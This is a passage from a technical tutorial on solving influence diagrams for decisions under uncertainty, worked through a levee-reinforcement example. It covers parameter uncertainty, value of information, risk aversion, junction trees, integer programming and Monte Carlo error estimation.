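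Everyday practice is less careful. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 company submissions to the body that appraises new treatments for Britain's health service. Of these submissions, 23 used figures supplied by experts, for a total of 173 parameters, but only four gave details of how those figures were obtained.

### When the means are enough

An analyst with a prior for every parameter might expect to have to try thousands of combinations of values. Often a single calculation with the means gives the exact answer. If the authority skips the survey and leaves the levee alone, the expected cost is

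$$C = 100\,[\,q\,\theta_w+(1-q)\,\theta_s\,]$$

where q is the probability that the levee is weak, and θ_w and θ_s are the breach probabilities of a weak and a sound levee. If two of these numbers stay fixed, the cost is a straight line in the third, and on a straight line the average of the costs is the cost at the average. Suppose θ_w is 0.10 or 0.30 with equal probability. The expected cost is then 2.8 or 6.8, and the average is 4.8, exactly as with θ_w = 0.20.

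The probability of any path through an influence diagram is a product of one entry from each table. If a parameter appears in only one table, no path contains it twice, so it is never squared. The expected cost under a fixed policy is then multilinear, meaning linear in each parameter separately. Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2012), in *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits*, use this property to find how far a parameter can move before a different strategy becomes best. For independent parameters, the mean of a product is the product of the means, and therefore

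$$E[\,C(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k)\,]=C(E[\theta_1],\dots,E[\theta_k])$$

This also requires that nobody learns anything about the parameters before a decision. When all these conditions hold, an analyst who wants only the expected cost has no need to sample the parameters, because even ten thousand draws would give the same answer plus a random error.

In *A symbolic algebra for the computation of expected utilities*, Leonelli, Riccomagno and Smith (2016) use a computer to write the expected utility as a polynomial, with the parameters left as symbols. The analyst can then substitute different values without solving the diagram again.

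### Repeated exposure

The Rate node violates one of the conditions because it has arrows into ten Breach nodes. The probability of at least one breach in ten years is 1 − (1 − θ)¹⁰, which is 0.049 at the lower rate and 0.369 at the higher, with an average of 0.209. An analyst who used the mean rate of 0.025 would get 0.224, which is too high. The probability rises more slowly as θ increases, because a second breach in the same ten years adds nothing to it.

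The error is in the opposite direction for repeated disasters. The probability of two or more breaches is 0.036, but the mean rate gives only 0.025. Howard showed that the probability of a given number of events in n trials depends on the first n moments of the prior (the averages of θ, θ², ..., θⁿ), not just the mean.

Whether uncertainty about the breach rate matters depends on the costs. If every breach costs 100 and the authority always rebuilds, it needs only the expected number of breaches, which depends only on the mean rate and is 10 × 0.025 = 0.25 with or without the uncertainty. If the first breach destroys a town that nobody rebuilds, the authority needs the probability of at least one breach, 0.209, which does depend on the uncertainty.

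Health economists have the same problem with Markov models, in which simulated patients move between states such as "healthy" and "dead". *Deterministic and Probabilistic Analysis of a Simple Markov Model* (Thom, 2022) compared two treatments in 10,000 versions of a small model, once with the mean parameters and once with an average over 1,000 draws. At first, the two methods seemed to differ by £8,353 in the estimated net benefit of one treatment over the other. Then a reader found a mistake in the code, which added treatment costs in every cycle of one calculation but only in the first cycle of the other. A correction two months later (Thom, 2022) reduced the average difference to £6.82. The methods still favoured different treatments in about 2% to 7% of cases. Some of these disagreements are probably due to random error, since the differences scatter almost evenly around zero.

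The gap can be much larger in practice. In a British appraisal of the drug rivaroxaban, the estimated cost per year of healthy life was £16,602 with the mean parameters and £8,138 with sampling.

### Parameters that rise together

Suppose a levee's breach probability is 0.01 or 0.09, and the loss from a breach is 50 or 150. Each value has a probability of one half. If the two parameters are independent, the means give the right expected loss, 0.05 × 100 = 5. But a deep, fast river is both more likely to break through and likely to do more damage. If the high probability always goes with the high loss, the expected loss is

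$$\tfrac12(0.01\times 50)+\tfrac12(0.09\times 150)=7$$

The difference of 2 is the covariance of the two parameters, which measures how strongly they vary together. If high values of one went with low values of the other instead, the expected loss would be 3.

The analyst can represent the dependence between the breach probability and the loss in the diagram with an arrow between them or, better, with a node for the river's height that points to both. An analyst who interviews experts about each quantity separately can miss this dependence. Even if two experts gave perfect distributions for the breach probability and the loss, an analyst who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by 2 million euros.

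### Learning before the next decision

The two-rate levee has a probability of 0.951 of going ten years without a breach at the lower rate, and 0.631 at the higher. Observing this raises the authority's probability for the lower rate from 0.50 to 0.60 and reduces the probability of a breach in the following year from 0.025 to 0.021.

That can change a decision. Suppose a temporary barrier costs 2.3 million euros a year to hire and would certainly prevent a breach costing 100 million. An authority with no record of the levee should hire it, because the expected loss without it is 2.5 million a year. If the authority's records show ten quiet years, the expected loss is only 2.1 million, and it should not hire the barrier. Under a model that used a breach probability of 0.025 in every year, hiring the barrier would be the better choice in both cases.

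Here the same parameter affects both the evidence and the later loss, and the best action changes when the probability crosses 0.023. In *Three new sensitivity analysis methods for influence diagrams*, Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2012) identify the choice of the best action and risk aversion as sources of nonlinearity in these diagrams.

If the authority without records knew the true rate, it would hire the barrier only if the rate was the higher one. Its expected cost would fall from 2.3 to 1.4, so the information is worth 0.9. Knowing whether the levee would breach this year would be worth 2.2, since the authority would then need the barrier in only one year in forty. Howard proved that knowing in advance whether an event will happen is always worth at least as much as knowing its probability.

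### Lives, weights and future costs

A flood can kill people and destroy habitats as well as property. An authority can convert these losses into money to compare them with the price of reinforcement. Thom's net benefit, for example, values a year of life in full health at £20,000 and subtracts the cost of treatment.

To value deaths, economists often start from what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. If each of 100,000 residents would pay 30 euros to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay 3 million to prevent one expected death. The levee's breach cost of 100 million could then consist of 70 million in damage and ten deaths at 3 million each. At 6 million per death, the breach would cost 130 million, and the expected saving from reinforcing without a survey would rise from 0.8 million to 1.94 million. One objection is that poorer people can pay less,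 so their lives would count for less unless the authority used the same figure for everyone.

The alternative is to score each attribute from 0 to 1 and give it a weight. Leonelli and colleagues cover both the plain weighted sum and a version in which attributes interact. For two attributes, the utility is

$$U=k_1U_1+k_2U_2+h\,k_1k_2\,U_1U_2$$

The number h makes the utility equal 1 when both scores are 1. Suppose a low cost has a weight of 0.5 and an undamaged habitat a weight of 0.3. The interaction term is then 0.2 × U₁U₂, which adds the full 0.2 only if both attributes are at their best. If the weights add up to 1, h is zero and only the weighted sum remains. A weight also depends on the range of its scale, so a weight of 0.3 for the habitat is hard to interpret until the authority has decided whether the worst score stands for the loss of one field or of the whole wetland.

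Carriger and Newman (2012), in *Influence Diagrams as Decision-Making Tools for Pesticide Risk Management*, built a diagram for a manager who wants to kill mosquitoes without harming life in nearby ponds. They based the ecological probabilities on simulations of spray drift and data from toxicity experiments, but used hypothetical values for the outcomes. They note that influence diagrams can be harder to apply than networks without decisions because utilities are difficult to elicit.

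Costs in different years need a common scale too. With a discount rate r, a cost in t years is divided by (1 + r)ᵗ. At the 3.5% a year that Thom uses, a breach costing 100 counts for 71 if it happens in ten years and 18 in fifty. At 1%, the breach in fifty years counts for 61, so the choice of rate can determine whether a long-lived levee is worth building. Replacing an uncertain discount rate with its mean is also misleading. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 6%, the breach in fifty years counts for 33 on average, compared with 18 at the mean rate of 3.5%.

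### Aversion to risk

Analysts often choose an exponential utility for an authority that fears a ruinous loss. The utility of a cost X is −e^(X/ρ), where ρ is the risk tolerance, in the same units as X. A lower ρ means greater risk aversion. For example, someone with a risk tolerance of 50 million euros would be almost indifferent between accepting and refusing a coin toss that wins 50 million or loses 25 million.

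Utilities of this kind have no meaning on their own, so analysts convert them back into money. The certainty equivalent is the sure cost that the authority would consider exactly as bad as the gamble:

$$CE=\rho\,\ln E\!\left[e^{X/\rho}\right]$$

For the original levee without a survey, the probability of a breach is 0.048 if the authority leaves it alone and 0.01 if it reinforces. With a risk tolerance of 50, the certainty equivalents are

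$$CE_{\text{leave}}=50\ln(0.952+0.048\,e^{2})=13.4$$

$$CE_{\text{reinforce}}=3+50\ln(0.99+0.01\,e^{2})=6.1$$

The expected costs are 4.8 and 4.0. Reinforcing is better by either measure, but its advantage grows from 0.8 to 7.3.

Risk aversion can also reverse a choice. Buying the survey and reinforcing only after a "weak" report has an expected cost of 2.36. With a risk tolerance of 50, this policy has a certainty equivalent of 5.2 and is still better than reinforcing without a survey. With a risk tolerance of 30, its certainty equivalent is 10.5, which is worse than the 10.2 for reinforcing straight away. The survey misses one weak levee in ten, and a sufficiently cautious authority would rather pay for the works than accept that risk.

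An uncertain cost now matters as well as an uncertain probability. If a breach costs 50 or 150 with equal probability, instead of exactly 100, the expected cost of leaving the levee alone is still 4.8, but with a risk tolerance of 50 the certainty equivalent rises from 13.4 to about 20.

The exponential form is convenient because a fixed payment, such as the 3 for reinforcement, adds directly to the certainty equivalent. But it also implies that a rich authority and a nearly bankrupt one with the same ρ would treat a given gamble identically, which is implausible when the losses could ruin one of them. Authorities that can't settle on a risk tolerance sometimes use the conditional value-at-risk instead, which is the average cost in a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%.

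## Solving a diagram exactly

Solving an influence diagram means finding the policy with the lowest expected cost. The levee authority has only six policies, so an analyst could calculate the expected cost of each and choose the lowest. Larger problems have too many policies for that. *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2012) gives the number of possible rules as kⁿ for a decision with k actions and n states of information. A yes-or-no decision made after five yes-or-no reports therefore has 2³² possible rules, and a sixth report raises the number to 2⁶⁴.

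Backward elimination finds the best rule without listing the others. The analyst starts with the last decision, averages over everything still unknown at that point, and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost in each state of information separately. With five reports, the analyst computes 64 expected costs, two for each of the 32 states. The analyst then replaces the decision with the cost of the best action in each state and moves back to the decision before it. This works because the decision maker remembers everything, so the action chosen in one state of information doesn't affect the costs in another.

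### The levee, solved backwards

The authority's last decision is whether to reinforce. Reinforcing costs 3 and leaves a 1% chance of a breach costing 100, so its expected cost is 4.0 whatever the authority has learned. The cost of leaving the levee alone depends on the probability that it is weak. A survey produces the report "weak" with probability 0.26, and by Bayes' rule the levee is then weak with probability 0.18/0.26 = 0.692. Leaving it alone after that report would cost

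$$100\times(0.692\times 0.20+0.308\times 0.01)=14.15$$

The report "sound" has probability 0.74, and given that report, the levee is weak with probability 0.02/0.74 = 0.027. The table leaves out the survey's fee, which the authority has already paid by the time it reads a report.

| What the authority knows | Probability that the levee is weak | Expected cost of reinforcing | Expected cost of leaving it alone |
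|---|---|---|---|
| No survey | 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Report "weak" | 0.692 | 4.0 | 14.15 |
| Report "sound" | 0.027 | 4.0 | 1.51 |

The authority should leave the levee alone if the report is "sound" and reinforce it if the report is "weak" or there is no survey. The first decision is whether to buy the survey. The expected cost with a survey is 0.26 × 4.0 + 0.74 × 1.51 = 2.16, or 2.36 with the fee. Without a survey it is 4.0. The best policy is therefore to buy the survey and reinforce only if the report is "weak". The survey is worth 4.0 − 2.16 = 1.84 before its fee, so the authority should buy it at any price below that. Reinforcing after a "sound" report but not after a "weak" one would have an expected cost of 6.84, which is worse than doing nothing.

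Reinforcing is the cheaper action whenever the probability that the levee is weak exceeds 3/19, about 0.158. For an authority that has bought the survey, the best rule is the same for any prior between about 2% and 63%, because within that range the two possible reports put the probability on opposite sides of 3/19. The decision without a survey is much more sensitive to the prior, since the assumed value of 0.2 is not far above the threshold.

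### Removing nodes and reversing arrows

A computer can do all this on the diagram itself, without drawing a tree. According to Shenoy, Scott Olmsted first suggested how in a 1983 dissertation, and Shachter gave the technique a sound mathematical footing in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams*, published in 1986. The algorithm removes nodes until a single value node remains, which holds the expected cost of the best policy. Shachter's later account describes these operations:

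- If a chance or decision node has no arrows out of it, delete it, because it can't affect the cost.
- If a chance node's only arrow leads to a value node, replace the cost there with its average and delete the chance node. The value node inherits the chance node's parents.
- If a decision node's only arrow leads to a value node, and the decision maker knows the states of all the value node's other parents, choose the best action for each combination of those states. Record the choices as the policy and delete the decision node.
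- If there are several value nodes, merge two of them by adding their costs.
- If a chance node X still has an arrow to another chance node Y, reverse that arrow with Bayes' rule.

For a reversal, the program multiplies the two tables and sums over X to get the new table for Y. It then divides the product by that sum to get the new table for X:

$$P(y)=\sum_x P(x)\,P(y\mid x),\qquad P(x\mid y)=\frac{P(x)\,P(y\mid x)}{P(y)}$$

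The two nodes also inherit each other's parents. A reversal isn't possible if a second path of arrows leads from X to Y, because the new arrow would complete a cycle.

In the levee diagram, the algorithm takes seven steps:

1. Remove Breach. Breach cost now depends on Condition and Reinforce?, and is 20 for a weak levee left alone and 1 otherwise.
2. Reverse the arrow from Condition to Report. After a survey, Report now has the probabilities 0.26 and 0.74, and Condition has the probabilities in the table above. Condition also inherits an arrow from Survey?.
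3. Remove Condition. Breach cost now depends on Survey?, Report and Reinforce?.
4. Add Reinforcement cost to Breach cost. The totals are the last two columns of the table.
5. Remove Reinforce?, keeping the cheaper action in each row.
6. Remove Report, which leaves 2.16 with a survey and 4.0 without.
7. Add Survey cost and remove Survey?, which leaves 2.36.

For the physician deciding whether to treat a patient, Shenoy counts 49 arithmetic operations with this method, ten fewer than with a tree. Some of the 49 are still unnecessary, as are some in the levee problem, where the program divides by 0.26 in step 2 and multiplies by 0.26 again in step 6. It could have made the same choice by comparing 0.26 × 4.0 = 1.04 with 0.26 × 14.15 = 3.68.

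The inherited parents are a more serious problem. If the authority receives ten yearly reports on the same levee before it decides, reversing all ten arrows gives Condition ten parents and a table with 1,024 rows.

### Clusters and treewidth

Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer (1994), in *From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees*, write backward elimination as a single formula in which averages and choices alternate. For the levee, with C for the total cost and the other letters as before, it is

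$$\min_{s}\sum_{r}\min_{a}\sum_{w,b}P(w)\,P(r\mid s,w)\,P(b\mid w,a)\,C(s,a,b)$$

The calculation runs from right to left. Two neighbouring sums can change places, but a sum and a minimum generally can't. If the program minimised over a before summing over w, it would find separate minimums for a weak levee and a sound one, as though the authority knew which it had. The answer would be 0.2 × 4.0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.6, which is too low.

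That figure is still useful because it is the correct cost for a diagram in which Reinforce? has an information arc from Condition. Shachter measures the value of information as the difference in cost between the diagrams with and without such an arc. Here it is 4.0 − 1.6 = 2.4, the most that the authority should pay for any information about the levee's condition. The survey provides about three quarters of that value.

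Most tables in a large diagram involve only a few variables. Jensen and colleagues take advantage of this by grouping the variables into overlapping clusters and joining the clusters into a junction tree. The program first links every pair of nodes that share a child, then drops the arrowheads and the value nodes. Next it eliminates the variables one by one. It always eliminates the variables that are unknown when a decision is made before it eliminates the decision itself. Each time, it links the variable's remaining neighbours to one another, and the variable and these neighbours form a cluster. Clusters that lie entirely inside another are unnecessary.

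The levee problem has two clusters. One contains Condition, Reinforce? and Breach, and the other contains Survey?, Report, Reinforce? and Condition. In the smaller cluster, the program averages over Breach to get four numbers, the expected breach cost for each combination of condition and action. It passes these to the larger cluster, where it does the remaining calculations without Breach.

Treewidth is the size of the largest cluster, minus one, in the tree that keeps that cluster as small as possible. The levee diagram has treewidth 3. The work grows exponentially with treewidth, since a cluster of 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million combinations of states and one of 40 has about a trillion. Large clusters can therefore make a fifty-node diagram infeasible to solve exactly, even though a thousand-node diagram with small clusters can be easy. Finding the best elimination order is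 NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

No-forgetting tends to make clusters large. In Lauritzen and Nilsson's junction tree for the pig breeder who keeps complete records, one cluster contains every test result and every treatment decision, so it grows with each monthly visit. If the breeder knows only the latest test result, the largest cluster stays the same size regardless of the number of months.

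### When decision makers forget

Limited memory keeps the clusters small, but it can make backward elimination impossible. Suppose the reinforcement comes in two halves that cost 1.5 each and are useless separately. Two offices each decide whether to pay for one half, without knowing the other's decision. With no survey, the expected cost is 4.0 if both pay, 4.8 if neither does, and 6.3 if only one does. Each office's best choice depends on the other's, so the analyst can't settle either decision first.

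Lauritzen and Nilsson propose single-policy updating for such cases. The program starts with any policy, finds the best rule for one decision while holding the others fixed, and moves on to the next. It stops when a full round brings no improvement. The expected cost never rises, but the program may stop at a local optimum, a policy that no change to a single decision can improve. If it starts with neither office paying, it keeps that policy, with an expected cost of 4.8, because either office paying alone would raise the cost to 6.3.

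In the pig example, the program starts by deciding every treatment with a coin toss, which gives an expected income of 644 kroner. Improving the third decision raises this to 667, the second to 690, and the first to 727. The resulting policy is never to treat in the first month, and afterwards to treat whenever the latest test is positive. There are only 64 policies of this kind, so Lauritzen and Nilsson could check that this one is the best. A breeder with complete records can expect 729, only 2 kroner more.

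Checking every policy is rarely possible, but it may be possible to find an upper bound on what the best one earns. Lauritzen and Nilsson do this by supposing that the breeder also sees the pig's true health in the previous month. The extra information can't lower the best achievable earnings, and this version of the problem is easy to solve exactly. Its best policy earns 732 kroner, so the 727 is at most 5 kroner below the optimum.

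The easy diagrams are called soluble. In these, the program can settle the decisions one at a time, each with a rule that is best whatever happens at the decisions it hasn't settled yet. Every diagram with no-forgetting is soluble. Even so, the starting policy matters. Suppose the program starts the levee problem with no survey and reinforcement in every case. Adding a survey would only add its fee, because the authority would reinforce the levee regardless of the report. Changing the response to a report would achieve nothing either, because there is no report, so the program is stuck at 4.0. If it instead starts with a coin toss at each decision and improves the last decision first, every report has some chance of arriving, so it finds the right response to each and then chooses to buy the survey.

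Limited-memory diagrams can be hard to solve even when their clusters are small. Mauá and colleagues had already proved that finding the best policy is NP-hard even when the treewidth is two, no node has more than three states, and the decision makers observe nothing. If nodes can have any number of states, no fast algorithm can guarantee a policy within any reasonable factor of the best utility, unless P = NP. These are worst-case results, and Mauá and colleagues report that their exact algorithm solved many problems in a feasible time.

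They also give a more encouraging result, an approximation algorithm for diagrams in which the treewidth and the number of states both have a fixed limit. The algorithm carries sets of partial policies through the tree and drops any policy that another in its set nearly matches. For any chosen ε > 0, the best utility is at most 1 + ε times the utility of the policy it finds, and the running time grows polynomially in 1/ε.

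For rare disasters, this guarantee still allows a large relative error in expected cost. The algorithm scales utility from 0 to 1. If 0 is the levee's worst outcome, a cost of 103.2 million euros, and 1 is no cost, the best policy has a utility of 0.977. An error of 1% would allow a policy with a utility of 0.967, which raises the expected cost from 2.36 to 3.36 million euros. To get within 0.1 million euros of the best policy, the analyst would need an ε of about 0.1%.

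### Integer programs

Another approach is to translate the diagram into a problem general-purpose optimisation software can solve, such as a mixed-integer linear program, which maximises a linear formula under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The solver first ignores that restriction, which makes the problem easy and gives a bound on the true answer. It then splits the problem into cases, such as "survey" and "no survey", and repeats the process for each. A tight bound lets the solver discard most cases early.

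Salo, Andelmin and Oliveira (2022), in *Decision programming for mixed-integer multi-stage optimization under uncertainty*, use a variable z(a | i) that equals 1 if the policy prescribes action a in state of information i, and 0 otherwise. Each path j through the problem also has a variable xⱼ, which equals 1 if the policy chooses every action on that path. The program is

$$\max_{z,x}\ \sum_j p_j\,U_j\,x_j\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_a z(a\mid i)=1\ \text{ for every } i$$

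with further constraints that set xⱼ to 0 if the policy rejects any action on path j. Here pⱼ is the product of the chance probabilities along the path and Uⱼ is its utility, and the computer works out both beforehand. The levee problem has 24 paths, of which the best policy activates eight. This method, Decision Programming, doesn't require no-forgetting. But it needs a variable for every path, so it brings back the exponential growth of the decision tree.

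Parmentier, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Integer programming on the junction tree polytope for influence diagrams*, avoid listing the paths. They use a rooted junction tree, whose links all point away from one starting cluster. The program's variables are the probabilities of each combination of states within a cluster, and its constraints require these probabilities to be consistent for any nodes that neighbouring clusters share. A node that appears in two clusters also appears in every cluster between them (*Solving decision problems with endogenous uncertainty and conditional information revelation*, 2023). The size of the program depends on the treewidth instead of the number of paths. For soluble diagrams, Parmentier and colleagues proved that the whole-number restriction is unnecessary, because the bound found without it is already the exact answer. Salo and colleagues note that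 single-policy updating is faster for these diagrams, so the integer program is mainly useful for diagrams that are not soluble.

Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of variables in Decision Programming. A policy can react only to what the decision maker observes, so paths with the same observations and actions are either all active or all inactive, and one variable can represent them all. In the levee problem, grouping paths that differ only in the levee's condition or in whether it breaches reduces the 24 variables to six. A further constraint allows at most one combination of actions for each set of observations, which tightens the bound.

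Terho and colleagues tested the methods on 50 random versions of each problem, allowing an hour and 16 gigabytes of memory for each. In the turbine problem, an operator decides whether to inspect a turbine or its sensor and then how much maintenance to do. In the oil problem, a prospector chooses among several geological tests before deciding whether to drill. The lake problem is about diluting the polluted water of Tuusulanjärvi in Finland, and its objective is the average outcome in the worst 20% of cases. The table shows average total times in seconds with the solver's default settings, counting only the versions solved to optimality.

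| Problem | Terho and colleagues | Rooted junction trees | Decision Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine, 3 levels per quantity | 2.6 | 42 | None solved |
| Turbine, 4 levels | 49 | 758 (10 of 50 solved) | None solved |
| Turbine, 6 levels | 1,111 | None solved | None solved |
| Oil, 6 tests | 10 | 804 | 1,878 |
| Oil, 7 tests | 107 | None solved | None solved |
| Oil, 8 tests | None solved | None solved | None solved |
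| Lake, 5 levels | 0.1 | 8.1 | 3,079 (1 of 50 solved) |
| Lake, 9 levels | 1.1 | 3,080 (37 of 50 solved) | None solved |
| Lake, 10 levels | 1.7 | None solved | None solved |

Grouping the paths saves more when more of the uncertain quantities stay hidden. In the turbine problem, the operator can observe only five of the nine uncertain quantities. When each quantity has six levels, Decision Programming needs about 90 million path variables, while the new method needs about 70,000. In the oil problem, only two quantities stay hidden, so grouping saves less, and the computer runs out of memory with eight tests.

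These problems also lack the repeating structure that suits junction trees. When the prospector can see each test result before choosing the next test, junction trees are more efficient, and Terho and colleagues conclude that no method is always best. For a levee that the authority surveys every year, I expect junction trees to be more efficient.

### Constraints and the worst cases

An integer program can include requirements that backward elimination can't handle. Suppose the government requires a breach probability of at most 1.2%. Without this limit, the best policy for the levee has a breach probability of 1.38%, so the authority would have to reinforce in every case, at an expected cost of 4.0. To impose the limit, the analyst adds up the probabilities of the active paths that end in a breach and constrains the total to be at most 0.012.

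A budget works the same way, with a limit of zero on the probability of overspending. If the authority may never spend more than 3.0 on protection, it can't pay for both the survey and the works, which together cost 3.2. Its best remaining policy is to reinforce without a survey, which raises the expected cost from 2.36 to 4.0.

The objective can change too. For the worst share α of cases, the conditional value-at-risk is

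$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_c\rho(c)\,c,\qquad\sum_c\rho(c)=\alpha$$

Here ρ(c) is the part of that worst share in which the cost is c. Under the policy with the lowest expected cost, a breach costs 103.2 with probability 0.0026 (after reinforcement) and 100.2 with probability 0.0112 (without it). Together these fill only 1.38 percentage points of the worst 5%. The other 3.62 come from cases in which the authority pays 3.2 for the survey and the works and no breach follows. The average is

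$$\frac{0.0026\times103.2+0.0112\times100.2+0.0362\times3.2}{0.05}=30.1$$

Reinforcing without a survey has an average cost of (0.01 × 103 + 0.04 × 3)/0.05 = 23.0 over the worst 5% of cases. An authority that cares only about those cases should therefore skip the survey and reinforce, although this costs 1.64 more on average over all cases. Over the worst half of cases, the survey policy is better, with an average cost of 4.5 against 5.0 for reinforcing without a survey.

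Backward elimination fails here because which outcomes fall in the worst 5% depends on the whole policy. The analyst can't tell whether a cost of 3.2 after the report "weak" is in the worst 5% without knowing how many breaches the policy allows after the report "sound". The integer program treats the cost at which the worst 5% begins as a variable and uses additional 0-or-1 variables to mark the costs beyond it. Terho and colleagues also have to make the program count every path the policy allows, because otherwise the solver could lower the measured risk by leaving out the bad outcomes.

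### Continuous quantities

All these methods need a finite list of states, but water levels and repair costs vary continuously. Analysts usually divide each range into steps, a process called discretisation. Terho and colleagues warn that limited computing power may force analysts to use coarser steps than they would like and make the recommendations less accurate.

Suppose the river's next peak is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4 metres, and water above 3.9 metres flows over the levee and does 100 million euros of damage. The authority gets an exact forecast and can then put up a temporary barrier for 3 million euros. It should do so only when the forecast is above 3.9 metres, which has a probability of 0.025, so the expected cost is 0.025 × 3 million = 75,000 euros.

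If an analyst uses four one-metre steps and represents each by its midpoint, the highest level is 3.5 metres. The river then never overtops the levee in the model, so the authority never puts up the barrier, at a true expected cost of 2.5. If the analyst instead gives the top step its correct 10% chance of overtopping, the authority puts up the barrier for every forecast above 3 metres, at an expected cost of 0.75. This is still ten times the cost of the best policy, because forecasts of 3.1 and 3.95 metres fall in the same step.

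Steps of 10 centimetres would solve the problem, but one node would then have 40 states. If every quantity in the turbine problem had 40 levels instead of six, even the method of Terho and colleagues would need over 900 million variables. An analyst can reduce the number of states by using fine steps only where the best action might change, such as near the top of the levee.

Some methods don't divide continuous quantities into steps. If the uncertain quantities follow normal distributions, an algorithm can work with their means and variances, but the version that Terho and colleagues describe doesn't allow decisions to influence those distributions. Other methods approximate each distribution with pieces of exponential curves, which are easy to integrate. Sampling draws the water level directly from its distribution, but the result has a random error.

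## Estimating the value of combinations of actions by Monte Carlo sampling

Monte Carlo sampling can handle the river example without dividing the water level into steps. A computer draws a random height between 0 and 4 metres, calculates what that flood would cost, and repeats this thousands of times. The average of the simulated costs is an estimate of the expected cost. The work for each draw grows only in proportion to the number of nodes, however large the clusters are, so a diagram that no exact method can solve may still be easy to sample. However, the estimate has a random error, which can lead to the wrong choice if two options have similar costs.

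### The algorithm

The options to compare can be fixed combinations of actions or policies. The program then works as follows:

1. List the options.
2. Draw a value for every uncertain parameter from its prior.
3. Go through the other nodes in the order of the arrows, so that each node comes after its parents. At a chance node, draw a state using the probabilities for the parents' states. At a decision node, take the action that the option prescribes.
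4. Add up the value nodes to get the option's cost in this draw.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other options.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are m draws.
7. For each option, average the m costs and calculate a standard error.

The program generates each random value from a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It calls the levee weak if the number is below 0.2. For a continuous quantity, it treats the number as a probability and finds the value below which the quantity falls with that probability. Analytica's *Monte Carlo and probabilistic simulation* describes this procedure for Analytica, a commercial program whose models are influence diagrams.

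Suppose the first three random numbers are 0.13 for the condition, 0.47 for the report and 0.08 for the breach. The levee is weak, because 0.13 is below 0.2. A survey would report "weak", because 0.47 is below 0.9. The levee breaches if the authority leaves it alone, because 0.08 is below 0.20, but it holds after reinforcement, because 0.08 is above 0.01. In this draw, doing nothing costs 100, reinforcing without a survey costs 3, and buying the survey and following its report costs 3.2.

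The levee table has no uncertain parameters, so step 2 does nothing for it. For the levee with two possible yearly breach rates, the program draws one rate and uses it for all ten years. Drawing a new rate every year would repeat the mistake of copying the Rate node into every slice.

Simulating one set of events for each sampled set of parameters is enough to estimate an expected cost. Some analysts use a double loop, simulating many events for each parameter value, but this wastes effort. Suppose a breach of the two-rate levee costs 100 and the analyst has time to simulate 1,000 single years. Drawing a new rate for each year gives a standard error of 0.49. Drawing only 10 rates and simulating 100 years for each gives 0.80, because 10 draws are too few to represent the two rates evenly. The double loop is useful for estimating how much the expected cost varies with the rate.

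### How large the error is

If the costs in the m draws are C₁, ..., C_m and their average is C̄, the standard error is

$$SE=\frac{s}{\sqrt m},\qquad s^2=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^m (C_i-\bar C)^2$$

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the costs vary from one draw to the next. When m is large, the average is within two standard errors of the true expected cost about 95% of the time. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of m, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

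The same formula gives the number of draws, m, needed for a target precision. For a 95% confidence interval of total width w, m must exceed (4s/w)². Analytica's *Selecting the Sample Size* recommends estimating s from a trial run of about ten draws. If s is 40 and the interval can be at most 20 wide, 64 draws are enough. Calculating m this way is quicker than the common practice of adding draws until the results seem stable.

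A trial run of ten draws is an unreliable way to estimate s for rare disasters, though. If the authority leaves its levee alone, the chance of a breach is 4.8%, so ten draws have a 61% chance of containing no breach. Every cost in the trial is then zero, so the estimate of s is zero, when its true value is 21.4. With s at zero, the formula gives zero further draws. For a yes-or-no disaster, it is safer to calculate s from a rough guess at the probability.

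Without a survey, the levee authority has to choose between leaving the levee alone, at an expected cost of 4.8, and reinforcing it, at 4.0. With 1,000 separate draws for each option, the standard errors are 0.68 and 0.31. The variances (squared standard errors) of independent estimates add up, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.68^2+0.31^2}=0.75$$

The true difference of 0.8 is barely larger than this. If the error follows a normal distribution, the chance that the wrong option looks cheaper is

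$$P(\text{wrong choice})\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.8}{0.75}\right)\approx 14\%$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. How good such an approximation is depends on the gap between the two best options and the number of draws, according to Shin, Broadie and Zeevi, in *Tractable Sampling Strategies for Ordinal Optimization*.

An analyst who reports only "4.8 ± 0.68" and "4.0 ± 0.31" therefore omits the most useful number, the error of the difference. Two methods can reduce this error with little extra work.

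### Sharing the random numbers

The program can use the same draws for both options, as in the example with 0.13, 0.47 and 0.08. Both options then face the same levee and the same luck. For two estimates A and B,

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

Shared random numbers make the covariance positive, because in any draw where the reinforced levee breaches, the unreinforced levee breaches too. The two costs now differ by exactly 3, the cost of the works, unless the levee is weak and the breach number lies between 0.01 and 0.20, which happens in 3.8% of draws. The standard error of the difference falls from 0.75 to 0.60, and the chance of a wrong choice falls from 14% to 9%.

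Sharing random numbers helps more when the options are more alike. Buying a survey and reinforcing whatever it shows costs exactly 0.2 more than reinforcing without one. With shared random numbers, the difference is 0.2 in every draw, so its standard error is zero. Separate draws give a standard error of 0.44, and the ignored survey would appear to save money about a third of the time.

Each node has to use the same random numbers in every option. If a program takes all its random numbers from a single stream, an option with a survey uses one more than an option without, and from then on the number used for the breach in one option is used for the condition in the other. Giving each node its own stream prevents this.

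### Averaging out the last event

Instead of simulating the breach, the program can draw the levee's condition, look up the probability of a breach given that condition and the action, and record the expected cost. This cost is 20 for a weak levee left alone, 1 for a sound levee left alone, and 4 for either after reinforcement. The exact solution does the same calculation when it removes the Breach node, but here the program does it within each draw.

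The variance of the cost has one part that comes from the condition w and another that comes from the breach:

$$\mathrm{Var}(C)=\mathrm{Var}\big(E[C\mid w]\big)+E\big[\mathrm{Var}(C\mid w)\big]$$

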